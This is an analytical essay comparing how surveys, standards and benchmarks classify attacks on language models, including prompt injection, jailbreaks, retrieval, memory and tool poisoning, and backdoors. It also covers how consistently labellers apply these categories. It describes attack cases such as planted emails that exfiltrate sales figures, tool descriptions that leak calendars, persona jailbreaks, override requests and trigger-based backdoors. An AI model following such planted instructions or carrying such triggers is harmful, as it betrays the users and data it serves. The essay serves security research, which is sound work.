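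The planted request has two targets, so anyone who wants a single label for it has to choose between injection and jailbreak. Learn Prompting describes jailbreaking as an attack on a model "without any developer instructions", which makes the planted request only an injection. But the same article's first example of a jailbreak is a well-known persona prompt used on ChatGPT, and Willison shows that much of what restricts ChatGPT is developers' instructions. Taken literally, the definition would exclude attacks on such products, including some of the most familiar jailbreaks.

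Willison, too, sometimes uses "prompt injection" more loosely than the 2024 definition. In one post, Willison describes a chatbot that began answering questions as a gerbil after it retrieved release notes for Willison's software, which contained an example prompt about a witty gerbil. Willison called this an "accidental indirect prompt injection". Trusted and untrusted text had mixed, but this is not an injection by the working definition because no attacker wrote the text.

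Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* also describes the problem more broadly, as the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in the same context. This description suits agents, which may read from many sources, better than the older picture of a user's text inserted into a template. In August 2026, however, Willison agreed with a reader that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed any instructions from the malicious website. So an attack fits the classic definition only if the model treats some of the untrusted content as an instruction.

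Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by how it works, so an attack can be both. Someone classifying an attack asks separately whether it overrode the instructions of an application or user and whether it defeated the model's safety training, rather than choosing between targets.

They give examples to show that neither category contains the other. Extracting a confidential system prompt is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. The "grandma" exploit, in which a user asks a model to play a grandmother who used to recite dangerous instructions, is a jailbreak but not an injection if the model has no system prompt. These examples settle the question for anyone who accepts both definitions. They also show that OWASP must define injection differently, but they don't show that OWASP is wrong, since someone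 who thinks one category contains the other could reject the definition of injection used here.

The overlap rule handles all four cases, and the working definitions used here are of the same kind. It does require care with totals. The four cases include three injections and two jailbreaks, but one attack is both, so the number of attacks is

|I ∪ J| = |I| + |J| − |I ∩ J| = 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

Adding the two categories together would give a total of five. A dataset that allows only one label per attack cannot record the overlap.

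The rule also makes the label depend on the setting. Damianakis and Psounis state that without a system prompt or a user's instructions to override, an attack is not an injection, "however it is phrased". The grandmother story is only a jailbreak when sent to a bare model, but it is also an injection when sent to a customer-service bot whose instructions limit it to questions about orders. This is reasonable, but it means that a dataset of attacks needs to record the setting as well as the text. Damianakis and Psounis's own collection, PICorpus, has 444,498 distinct attack instructions, with metadata such as the source, delivery route and application environment. They also leave out benchmarks that consist of harmful requests with no surrounding instructions.

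A reasonable argument for treating prompt injection and jailbreak as a single class is that they exploit much the same weakness. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where a passage came from largely by its style, which Willison read as confirmation that models cannot reliably tell privileged text from untrusted text. In Damianakis and Psounis's ranking of instructions, jailbreaks attack the model maker's rules at the top and injections attack the rules below, which makes the two look like versions of the same failure. Li and Fung open their discussion with an attack that tells a model to ignore its instructions and explain how to hack a computer, and there seems little point in arguing over which half matters more.

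Some early evidence suggests that the two attacks succeed at different rates despite exploiting the same weakness. Perez and Ribeiro tested goal hijacking on 35 prompts for GPT-3 applications. According to a summary of their paper, attempts to make the strongest model print a harmless phrase succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for "I hate humans" and 49 per cent for a more violent phrase. All of these attacks tried to override the application's instructions, but the hostile ones also requested output that the model might have tended to avoid. The test was small, the model is now very old, and the phrases differed in wording as well as in hostility, so the gap may have other causes. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that success at one attack measures success at the other.

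Schulhoff and colleagues used a harmless target phrase in their competition, partly so that a computer could check for it and partly to avoid generating harmful content. They reasoned that if people could force a model to print an arbitrary phrase, they might also be able to make it produce toxic text. This may be true, but the competition didn't test it. Its results are good evidence about overriding an application's instructions, but much weaker evidence about defeating safety training. The term "prompt hacking" covers both, which makes the difference easy to miss.

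Although Li and Fung group these attacks under one main heading, their summary table keeps most of the distinction. It lists direct and indirect injection as basic types and jailbreaking as a separate, "goal-oriented" kind that often uses injection.

*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* draws the line by how an attack is disguised. Unusually, a person with only the text could often apply this rule. But many injections are not disguised as coming from the system. Willison's example of a dangerous email just contains a request for the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them. Text disguised as coming from the system is structural spoofing, which is only one of Damianakis and Psounis's six classes, so a strict disguise rule would leave out much of the other five. The survey doesn't apply its own rule that strictly, since its example of goal hijacking begins with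 a plain request from the user to ignore earlier instructions.

### Which disagreements change the label?

The disagreement over the role-play is the least serious, because every source in the table would call it a jailbreak. They differ only over the broader category it belongs to. OWASP puts jailbreaks under prompt injection, Li and Fung put them in a joint class, and Damianakis and Psounis put them outside injection. Totals for "prompt injection" therefore cover different attacks, but a reader can usually correct for this by comparing subcategories, provided that the sources report them.

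There is even less disagreement about the data theft. Nearly everyone who classifies it calls it an injection, which may be why it has become the standard example of the term. Only a strict reading of the disguise rule might exclude it.

Sources classify prompt leaking differently. Willison, Damianakis and Psounis, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* and *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treat it as injection, while Iyer and colleagues treat it as information disclosure. The database from which Iyer and colleagues drew their papers lists it separately from both injection and jailbreak. Matching category names wouldn't resolve the difference, because only 7 of the 35 types of information disclosure in their taxonomy concern system prompts. The others include the recovery of training data, which need not involve an injection.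 Comparing their figures with another survey's would therefore require moving the 7 types individually.

The sources disagree about how many labels an attack like the planted request can have. It gets two under the overlap rule but only one under the route rule, and that one label records where the text came from, not what it achieved. Iyer and colleagues' second scheme, a matrix that crosses goals with defences, has a cell for attacks that defeat safety training through planted text. They left it empty because such an attack must get past two defences and usually combines two techniques. They acknowledge that people have demonstrated attacks of this kind, and *Pandora*, an attack on customised versions of ChatGPT, looks like one of them. The cell is therefore empty partly because the scheme allows each type of attack only one place.

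The change of definition that affects the most attacks may be whether prompt injection includes a user's instruction that overrides a developer's but asks for nothing harmful. The four cases only touch on this kind of attack, which is an injection under the target and overlap rules and a jailbreak in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy. Their taxonomy has 47 types of prompt injection among 430 types of attack, or 11 per cent. Moving all 27 types of instruction hijacking and all 7 types of system prompt extraction into the category would increase it by 72 per cent, to 81 types, or 19 per cent of the total. That is an upper limit, because some of the 27 may not override anybody else's instructions.

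## Where do they draw the lines around poisoning and backdoor?

"Poisoning" and "backdoor" are older terms than "prompt injection" and "jailbreak". They come from research on spam filters and image classifiers, where poisoning the training data was a method of attack and a backdoor was one possible result. Recent surveys often merge the two, and many writers now use both words for attacks that don't alter the training data.

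### A way in and a result

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program learning to recognise computer worms. In another early attack, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked more genuine messages. NIST calls this *availability poisoning* because it can make a system too unreliable to use. The attack has no trigger and makes the filter worse for everyone.

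*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker picks in advance, such as a specific photograph, and doesn't need a trigger. Backdoor poisoning, which relies on a trigger, appeared in 2017, when researchers altered training images to make a classifier respond to a small patch. Later attacks on facial recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

A backdoor can be in a model's architecture, the layout of its calculations, rather than in its training data or weights. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that survives even retraining from scratch. Searching the training data for tampered examples would not reveal it.

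| | The attacker tampers with training data | The attacker tampers with something else |
|---|---|---|
| **A trigger sets off the behaviour** | Altered examples teach a model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain phrase appears | Someone edits a model's weights or architecture so that it responds to a trigger |
| **No trigger** | Altered examples teach a model to keep mentioning chosen content, or make a spam filter block genuine email | Several organisations train a shared model, and one sends in false updates that make it less accurate |

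Under the working definitions, only the altered examples with a trigger phrase are both poisoning and a backdoor. The false updates are neither, because they tamper with the model directly and have no trigger.

### How surveys and standards treat the pair

Yang and colleagues define a single category, "Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks", as manipulating training data to make models fail in use. Most of their examples fit. In one, attackers tamper with the data for a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. But two examples concern documents in a retrieval database, and the survey describes one of these as working "in a training-free manner". Under the same heading for image generators, it lists the architectural backdoor and another that needs neither training nor data. The survey seems to include some attacks because of their result, even though a strict reading of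 its definition would exclude them for not manipulating training data.

NIST classifies backdoors as a kind of poisoning, which is consistent with its broad definition of poisoning as "adversarial attacks during the training stage". The definition covers tampering with the data, the labels, the source code or the model itself, so a backdoor edited into the weights counts as *model poisoning* even though no data changed. These definitions come from NIST's chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers.

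NIST divides poisoning into four overlapping categories: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. It says it sorts them by the attacker's objective, but model poisoning is a method of attack, and NIST describes availability, targeted and backdoor versions of it. A backdoor installed through false updates to a shared model therefore counts as both backdoor poisoning and model poisoning.

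OWASP's definition is probably the most familiar to security teams. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulation of "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data" that introduces vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases, so a backdoor is one possible result of poisoning. The entry also covers risks with no attacker, such as users who unknowingly enter private information that later appears in the model's answers.

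"Embedding data" is the ambiguous part. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and retrieval software commonly uses embeddings to find relevant documents. On a broad reading, the tea page is embedding data and the colleague has committed data poisoning. However, the entry later describes data poisoning as tampering with training data and recommends retrieval as a way to reduce false answers. It also names prompt injection as a way for an attacker to insert misleading data. OWASP has separate entries for prompt injection and for weaknesses in embeddings and retrieval, so the tea page could plausibly go under any of the three.

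Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 list for LLM applications on 4 August 2026. It still has all three categories, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

MITRE ATLAS separates the terms more clearly, with one technique for poisoning training data and another for backdoors. OWASP's 2025 entry cites the backdoor technique as "Backdoor ML Model". This separation works well for a catalogue of attackers' actions, because editing weights and planting false data are different actions.

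Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call backdoors a special case of poisoning. They define poisoning as altering data or feedback so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants, but they also apply the word to altering retrieved documents, memory and tool descriptions, which doesn't change what the model has learned. They summarise the whole family as attacks that preserve the model's normal usefulness. This describes a typical backdoor but would exclude the attack on the spam filter, which was meant to make the filter less useful. They do warn that "poisoning" is not enough on its own, because the poisoned object may be anything from pretraining data to a monitoring log.

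To keep attacks on training out of their taxonomy, Iyer and colleagues told the LLM that extracted attacks from their papers to skip "data poisoning, backdoor injection, weight manipulation" and similar techniques. Because this instruction lists techniques by name, it may not exclude exactly the same attacks as one based on the stage being attacked. A person checked 13 of the papers and found that the LLM had extracted 76 of 85 attacks. One of the nine it missed was *PoisonedRAG*, which is within the taxonomy's scope because it tampers with retrieved documents. Iyer and colleagues attribute the misses to the LLM's weaker grasp of lesser-known attacks. The word "poisoned" may also have contributed, but their check couldn't show whether it did.

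### Poisoning without training

Retrieval, memory and tool poisoning alter what a model reads rather than its training data. In *tool poisoning*, the attacker usually changes the description an agent reads when choosing a tool. The description of a weather service, for example, might tell the agent to include the user's calendar in every request.

| Term | What the attacker alters | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | Who files it under prompt injection |
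|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning of training data | Examples or ratings | During training | Until someone retrains or repairs the model | One scheme, as "virtual prompt injection" |
| Retrieval poisoning | Documents in a searchable store | When a question brings up the document | Until someone removes the document | Iyer and colleagues; NIST |
| Memory poisoning | Notes that an application keeps | When the application reads the note, often in a later session | Until someone deletes the note | Iyer and colleagues; OWASP's 2026 entry, as a delivery route |
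| Tool poisoning | A tool's description, or sometimes its output | Whenever the agent reads it | Until someone corrects or disconnects the tool | Iyer and colleagues |

All four can reasonably be called poisoning. In each, the attacker tampers with a source that other people trust and can then leave. The victim may be a stranger who uses the system weeks later. To prevent any of these attacks, a defender has to ask where stored material came from and who could change it. The term "prompt injection" alone doesn't convey this, because it also covers a user who types an instruction and sees the result at once.

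The repairs differ, though. Deleting a poisoned document can end the attack immediately, but a model that has already learned from a poisoned training example is unchanged when the example is deleted. NIST describes backdoors that survive retraining a model's last few layers on clean data. Retraining, however, would not help an office assistant whose shared folder still contained the tea page.

Iyer and colleagues list 47 types of prompt injection, of which 15 arrive through data sources, 19 involve agents and tools, and 4 depend on timing or stored state. Another survey might classify many of these 38 types (81 per cent of the total), though probably not all, as retrieval, tool or memory poisoning. So a taxonomy that excludes "data poisoning" by name may still contain dozens of attacks that other researchers call poisoning.

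Surveys can classify the same paper as either injection or poisoning. *AgentPoison* (2024) plants a few records in an agent's memory or knowledge base so that a chosen trigger retrieves them. Iyer and colleagues cite it as their reference for injection through data sources, while Yang and colleagues discuss what is evidently the same work under poisoning and backdoors. Iyer and colleagues also say that a 2026 agent security survey by Kim and colleagues covers threats such as tool poisoning and memory manipulation, but they map its coverage to indirect injection in their own matrix.

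These differences arise mostly because the surveys classify attacks along different axes, so a mapping between their taxonomies could match "tool poisoning" in one survey with "tool-based injection" in another if both described the altered object.

### "Data poisoning" as a kind of jailbreak

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) uses the term even more broadly. One of its seven families of jailbreaks is "data poisoning", which here means manipulating the conversation. An attacker might begin with innocent messages and gradually make them more harmful, fill the prompt with invented exchanges in which a model obeys harmful requests, or introduce false facts. These attacks don't change the training data, and their effect normally ends with the conversation.

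The data came from 48 participants on a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome, who each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations. The researchers found "data poisoning" in 198 of these, of which 34 succeeded (17.2 per cent), the highest rate of the seven families. Most conversations combined several techniques, so the others may account for some of that success. In the 36 conversations that used only gradual escalation, the attack succeeded 12 times (33 per cent).

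These results are useful evidence about persuading one small model over several messages, but not about training-data poisoning, which the participants had no chance to attempt. Although the paper defines its term clearly, someone who saw only "data poisoning, 17.2 per cent" in a results table would very likely misread it.

The choice of word has some basis. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and Giarrusso and colleagues explain the invented exchanges this way. If this counts as learning, the exchanges are "data that a model learns from", and the working definition of poisoning covers them. To exclude them, "learns" has to mean that training changes the model's parameters. Otherwise almost any misleading prompt would count as poisoning, and the term would no longer distinguish an attack on one conversation from an attack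 on everyone who uses the model.

### Triggers in the prompt

The word "backdoor" has come to cover more kinds of attack in a similar way. Yang and colleagues' list includes BadChain, a backdoor attack on chain-of-thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The attacker alters the worked examples in a prompt so that a chosen phrase leads to an extra, false step. When the phrase appears in a real question, the model tends to copy that step. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and removing the examples removes the backdoor.

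BadChain fits the working definition, which covers backdoors in systems as well as models, because the altered examples are part of the system for as long as the application keeps using them. But a definition that required tampering with training data or the model would exclude it. BadChain is arguably also a prompt injection, because it uses attacker-written text to override what the user asked for.

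Researchers also write about "triggers" that nobody planted. Iyer and colleagues describe CatAttack, in which three fixed, irrelevant pieces of text tripled the error rates of several reasoning models. Researchers found the texts by searching for inputs that confused the models. The affected models behave much like backdoored ones, working normally until a particular text appears. But CatAttack exploits a weakness the models already had, whereas an attacker installs a backdoor and chooses its trigger.

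A tester who has only the finished model may not be able to tell whether an attacker planted a trigger or the model learned it from ordinary data. Even having the training data may not be enough. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless one makes assumptions about the attack. For example, a model might learn to give odd answers about a certain town because an attacker planted false examples, or because people often write odd things about that town. Anyone who labels a trigger as a backdoor therefore needs evidence of where it came from, or should say that the label describes only the behaviour.

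### What counts as a successful attack

The definition that a benchmark uses affects what it measures. For availability poisoning, the natural measure is the fall in accuracy on ordinary inputs:

fall in accuracy = accuracy before the attack − accuracy after it

For a backdoor, it is the attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger:

backdoor success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output ÷ all triggered inputs

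Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly. After an attacker installs a backdoor, it answers 895 correctly and gives the attacker's chosen answer to 95 of 100 questions that contain the trigger. Accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but the backdoor success rate is 95 per cent. An availability attack might instead reduce the correct answers to 600, a fall of 30 points, but it has no trigger, so a backdoor success rate can't be calculated. A table that reported only accuracy would make the backdoor look harmless, while one that reported only backdoor success rates would leave out the availability attack.

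Even figures for attacks with the same aim can be hard to compare. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) found that researchers had tested attacks on image classifiers under inconsistent conditions, and that the results were highly sensitive to those conditions. The paper's benchmark sets standard conditions for attacks with and without triggers, and counts an attack as successful if the classifier gives a particular image the label the attacker wanted. This measure covers targeted poisoning and backdoors, but an attack that simply made the classifier worse at everything would score poorly. The benchmark therefore uses "poisoning" in a narrower sense than NIST does.

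*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for language models, groups attacks by their result rather than by how they are carried out. It includes backdoors installed through poisoned data, edited weights, changes to a model's internal activity and altered reasoning examples in the prompt. It counts an attack as successful if the trigger produces the intended behaviour. This is a sensible way to study backdoors, but an average across the benchmark would not be a success rate for data poisoning, because several of the attacks don't poison any data.

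In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied an attack that fits both "poisoning" and "backdoor". According to *AI PROMPT 002 LLM Poisoning* (Pchelnikau, 2025), as few as 250 poisoned documents can reliably create a backdoor. The number needed stayed roughly constant across models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers counted the attack as successful if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. They poisoned the training data but judged success by whether the backdoor worked, so the result does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a model worse in general, or to teach it a false belief that it would repeat without a trigger.

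Document counts such as 250 also mean different things depending on which object is poisoned. *Phantom*, the retrieval attack described earlier, needs only one document, but that doesn't make retrieval poisoning 250 times easier. Its document has to be in the store and be retrieved each time the attack works, whereas the backdoor remains even if the 250 documents are deleted after training. Yang and colleagues mention another attack in which altering 0.01 per cent of a dataset was enough to poison a model that handles images and text. Comparing that share with either count would require the size of the dataset and agreement on what counts as success.

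### Three versions of the tea page

Comparing the colleague's page with two variations helps show how the classification rules differ. The original page contains an instruction to recommend the tea. The false report contains no instruction, only the false statement that the office voted for the tea. The keyed page contains the original instruction, but the colleague has designed the page so that the software retrieves it only when a question mentions a particular celebrity. Labels in italics are inferred from a source's definitions or examples.

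| Rule | Original page | False report | Keyed page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working definitions | Retrieval poisoning and indirect injection | Retrieval poisoning | Retrieval poisoning, indirect injection and backdoor |
| NIST | Indirect injection | *Indirect injection, by "knowledge base poisoning"* | *Indirect injection* |
| Iyer and colleagues | *Injection* | *Unclear, since it gives no instruction* | *Injection* |
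| Yang and colleagues, by their definitions | *Injection* | *Neither poisoning nor injection* | *Injection* |
| Yang and colleagues, by their examples | *Injection, and perhaps poisoning* | *Poisoning* | *Injection, poisoning and backdoor* |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | *Retrieval poisoning and indirect injection* | *Retrieval poisoning* | *Retrieval poisoning and indirect injection, and perhaps a backdoor* |

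The original page is the easiest to classify. It is an injection under every rule, and the only question is whether to add a second label for the tampering. The false report is harder because it misleads the assistant without giving it instructions. A scheme that limits poisoning to training and injection to instructions has no category for it, even though the user gets the same bad advice about tea.

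Unlike the original page, the keyed page has an arbitrary trigger. The original is retrieved for questions about the kitchen because it is about the kitchen, which is how retrieval should work. The keyed page is triggered by the name of a celebrity who has nothing to do with tea, and the colleague could have picked a different celebrity without changing the advice. Arbitrariness is a workable test for separating a trigger from ordinary relevance, though some cases will be borderline, such as a page keyed to the name of a celebrity who advertises tea. By this test, the original page is not a backdoor.

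## Do people applying the same taxonomy give an attack the same label?

Two people using the same definition of a backdoor could disagree about whether a page keyed to a celebrity who advertises tea is one. In this respect, a taxonomy is like a marking scheme for an exam. If different examiners give the same essay different marks, a gap between two schools' averages may come from the examiners. Two of the projects already described, by Iyer and colleagues and by Damianakis and Psounis, tested how consistently labellers applied their categories.

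They used three measures. *Percentage agreement* is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) adjusts this for the agreement they would reach by chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Micro-F1* suits attacks that can have several labels, because it pools the labels from all the attacks and gives partial credit for overlap:

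micro-F1 = 2 × matching labels ÷ (labels from one side + labels from the other)

Suppose a model labels an attack "obfuscation" and "social engineering", and a person labels it only "obfuscation". The two sets aren't identical, but micro-F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ 3, or 0.67.

### Deciding what counts as one attack

Before labelling attacks, people have to decide which names refer to the same attack. Iyer and colleagues merged their 6,366 mentions of attacks into 2,521 groups. GCG had the most names, 29, and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak method, had 11 across 259 papers. Many of the mentions are different papers using the same name for the same attack, so the 60 per cent reduction doesn't measure inconsistent naming.

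Merging variant names required more than 50 hand-made clusters, plus rules against merging too much. One rule kept GCG separate from the general term "gradient-based". A manual check of 76 doubtful entries found 16 cases in which different methods had been grouped together. Another team could reasonably have merged more or fewer names, and so counted a different number of attacks before categorizing any of them.

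### How closely the labels match

| Who labelled | What they labelled | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues: two experts | 115 types of attack | 507 leaves (the lowest-level categories) | 70.4%, κ = 0.70 |
| The same experts | The same 115 | 24 matrix cells | 86.1%, κ = 0.84 |
| Iyer and colleagues: two LLMs | 200 types of attack | 507 leaves | 63.0% |
| The same LLMs | The same 200 | 24 matrix cells | 80.5% |
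| Damianakis and Psounis: an LLM and the first author | 300 attack texts | 6 classes, as many as apply | Micro-F1 = 0.97 |
| The same LLM and author | The same 300 | 34 techniques, as many as apply | Micro-F1 = 0.92 |

The two experts worked without seeing each other's answers, but an LLM had already assigned each attack to a leaf, and they either accepted its choice or proposed another. They chose different leaves for 34 of the 115 attacks. In 29 of these cases, one expert accepted the LLM's label while the other wanted a more specific leaf on the same branch. One expert accepted 92 per cent of the LLM's labels and the other 72 per cent. The paper's headline accuracy for the LLM is also 92 per cent, but it would probably have been much lower by the stricter expert's standard. Seeing the LLM's answer may also have made the experts' choices more similar.

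Agreement on matrix cells is higher partly because each leaf belongs to a fixed cell. Two experts who choose different leaves in the same cell still agree on the cell, as happened in 18 of the 34 disagreements. In the other 16, the experts chose different cells. For example, they disagreed about whether an attack that extracts documents from a retrieval system hijacks the system or steals information. It arguably does both, but the scheme allows only one answer. Information disclosure was the hardest category, with disagreements over the cell for 6 of its 15 attacks. After the experts discussed their disagreements, agreement on cells rose to 89.6 per cent.

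The two LLMs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, agreed on the attacker's goal for 94.5 per cent of attacks. Most of their disagreements over cells concerned the defence that an attack gets past. The human experts also agreed on the goal more often than on the cell, choosing the same goal in 108 of 115 cases. This is partly because there are only four goals to choose from, and partly because a goal is easier to identify from a description than the reason a defence failed.

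Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack texts and quote the words that justified each label. The first author then labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's labels or where the texts came from. Agreement between the author and the model was high by micro-F1 (0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques), but they chose identical sets of classes for only 87.3 per cent of the texts and identical sets of techniques for 56 per cent. Two runs of the same model on a separate 64 texts gave identical sets of techniques for 83 per cent.

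The model also applied these labels somewhat more often than the author did. It labelled 110 of the 300 texts as containing obfuscation, compared with the author's 100, and 142 as containing social engineering, compared with 131. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out in the totals. When Damianakis and Psounis used the author's labels to correct their totals for 4,000 texts from a public competition, the estimated share with social engineering fell from 66.6 to 59.3 per cent.

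### Why the scores cannot be ranked

The 0.97 and 0.70 in the table are not directly comparable, so the higher score does not show that Damianakis and Psounis have the more reliable taxonomy. Choosing one of 507 leaves is harder than deciding whether each of six classes applies. The labelled items were also different, with short descriptions of attack types in one project and the attack texts themselves in the other.

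The measures differ too. With 507 leaves, chance agreement is close to zero, so the experts' kappa of 0.70 is almost the same as their percentage agreement. Micro-F1 doesn't correct for chance, and the author applied one of the six classes, instruction manipulation, to 294 of the 300 texts. Giving every text only that label would produce a micro-F1 of 0.55. The model did far better, and its kappa for individual classes ranged from 0.90 to 0.97. But even these kappas aren't directly comparable with the experts', because the task and the labellers were different.

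Agreement with one author is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent coders. An author who helped design the categories knows what each was meant to cover, even where the written rules don't explain it. A match between the author and the model shows that the model can reproduce the author's reading of the rules, but not that two strangers with the same rulebook would agree with the author or with each other. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that they had no second human annotator and so cannot report agreement between people. Iyer and colleagues had the advantage of two people, but those two had seen the LLM's answers, whereas the author had not. Neither project shows how well people agree when they label attacks independently and from scratch.

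Even high agreement would not show that the labels are informative, because vague categories can produce it. Iyer and colleagues found that 60 of their leaf categories were catch-alls, each containing at least ten distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, contained 126 attacks. Two people who put an attack there would agree on the label but might have quite different attacks in mind. Iyer and colleagues recommend splitting such categories, which would make the labels more informative but could well lower agreement.

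### One label or several?

Some of the disagreements between the experts arose because they had to pick a single label. Taxonomies differ on whether labellers should have to.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out version 0.7 of MLCommons's jailbreak taxonomy, which assigns each prompt to exactly one leaf. MLCommons presented it in February 2026 as a methodology, leaving benchmark results to a later version 1.0. Its single-message jailbreaks fall into four main families:

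- *Perturbation* changes the wording but keeps the meaning, for example through misspelling or paraphrase.
- *Encoding abuse* hides the request in a code or an unusual format.
- *Overt carriers* openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona without any.
- *Composition and ordering* relies on how the parts of the message are arranged, such as a request split into harmless-looking fragments.

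Each family divides further, with one stated criterion at each branching point. When an attack seemed to fit two leaves, Maple and colleagues tried to sharpen the definitions before changing the structure. They argue that a benchmark needs each prompt to belong to only one category, because overlap would inflate the apparent coverage and make results harder to compare between versions. They also expect this rule to make annotators agree more often.

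A prompt that combines techniques goes under the dominant one. If none clearly dominates, the prompt stays out of the taxonomy for now.

Hong and colleagues give each attack method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations. Damianakis and Psounis also allow several labels, but attach them to individual passages in a text. They compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can contain several elements.

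### One composite attack under both rules

Suppose a user sends a shop's chatbot a message telling it to ignore the shop's instructions and play a fictional character who has no rules. The same message includes a harmful request written in a simple cipher. The labels in the table are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Rule | Labels for the message |
|---|---|---|
| Maple and colleagues | One leaf, for the dominant technique | *A leaf under overt carriers or encoding abuse, or none if neither clearly dominates* |
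| Iyer and colleagues | One leaf | *Possibly the single leaf for hybrid jailbreaks* |
| Hong and colleagues | Every category that applies | *Obfuscation and encoding; behaviour vulnerabilities, which include role-play* |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Every class that applies | *Instruction manipulation; scenario framing; obfuscation* |

With a single label, each message counts once, the categories add up to 100 per cent, and someone building a benchmark can set a quota for each category. But a label such as "encoding abuse" omits the fictional character, and a leaf for hybrids shows that the attack is a mixture without showing which techniques it combines.

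The dominant technique may also be hard to identify. Maple and colleagues want placement to depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but they define the dominant technique as the one that gets the request past the model's safeguards. The text alone may not show which technique does that. A tester could remove the cipher and then the character to see which mattered more, but the character might get the request past one model's safeguards and the cipher past another's. The same message would then belong in different leaves for different models.

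Recording all the labels avoids this problem and preserves the combination. But, as with overlapping injections and jailbreaks, the category totals no longer add up to the number of attacks, and a successful attack counts as a success in every category it belongs to. Labellers can also disagree in more ways, since each can miss a label or add one.

The choice of rule can change a reported success rate even when everyone agrees about what happened. Imagine 100 prompts that all use a cipher. Fifty use nothing else, and 5 of these succeed. The other fifty also use a fictional character, and 30 of these succeed. If every label counts, the success rate for ciphers is

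(5 + 30) ÷ 100 = 35 per cent.

If each prompt has one label, and the labellers judge the character to be dominant wherever it appears, the rate for ciphers is

5 ÷ 50 = 10 per cent.

Both figures are correct, but the character contributed to the 35 per cent. A reader with the full set of labels could find this out by separating the two groups, but nobody could tell from single labels that the prompts filed under the character had also used a cipher.

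### How often attacks combine techniques

Composites are common enough for the choice of rule to matter. Damianakis and Psounis found a median of two classes and three techniques per template across 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks, and only 38 per cent of the templates had a single class. These figures overstate the difficulty of choosing one label, because nearly every template counts as instruction manipulation, the class that includes plain commands. A template with two classes is often a command plus one trick, and the trick is the obvious label. Excluding instruction manipulation, the templates average 0.9 classes each.

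The competition texts, from LLMail-Inject, are much more mixed. Participants attacked a simulated email assistant protected by working defences and could adapt to what they saw. Only 4 per cent of the 4,000 sampled templates had a single class, or about 7.5 per cent after correction against the author's labels. Excluding instruction manipulation, the templates averaged 2.3 classes. Picking a dominant technique would be hard for many of these attacks. But they are all prompt injections against one kind of application, so they don't show how many jailbreaks the MLCommons taxonomy would have to leave out.

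### The missing comparison

Neither project had independent coders label the same attacks under several taxonomies, and nobody appears to have published such a study. A crosswalk doesn't show whether people would apply the categories the same way, because it only matches their names and definitions.

A direct test would give the same attack texts to several groups of coders, each using a different published rulebook without help from its authors. Comparing coders within a group would show how much the labels vary under one taxonomy, and comparing the groups would show how much more they vary when the taxonomy changes. Without those figures, if one survey found obfuscation in 30 per cent of attacks and another in 23 per cent, a reader couldn't tell whether the difference came from the attacks, the definitions or the labellers. The correction for social engineering in the competition texts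 was about as large, at 7.3 percentage points, even though the texts and the rulebook stayed the same.

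## Which attacks do benchmarks leave out, and is taxonomy the cause?

A benchmark may have no tests for a type of attack that its taxonomy leaves out, and readers of its scores may not notice. This is perhaps the most direct way a poor taxonomy could distort measurement. Iyer and colleagues compared well-known benchmarks with categories of their own and found large gaps, as did Damianakis and Psounis. However, the size of a gap depends on the categories used to measure it, and designers leave attacks out for many reasons besides a missing category.

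### An audit of six benchmarks

Iyer and colleagues' matrix crosses attackers' goals with the defences they get past. The four goals are bypassing safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting a service. They come from STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that software engineers use to look for weaknesses in a design. Iyer and colleagues dropped the other two, spoofing and repudiation (denying that one did something), because they thought neither applied to attacks on a model in use.

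Each of the six techniques corresponds to a defence that would stop it if the defence worked perfectly:

- *Instructional* attacks give the model a contrary order. They would fail against a model that always ranked instructions correctly.
- *Persuasion* uses deception or social pressure, and would fail if safety training could withstand manipulation.
- *Obfuscation* disguises the text, and would fail against a model that could decode every disguise.
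- *Cross-modal* attacks use images, audio or video to avoid safety measures designed for text.
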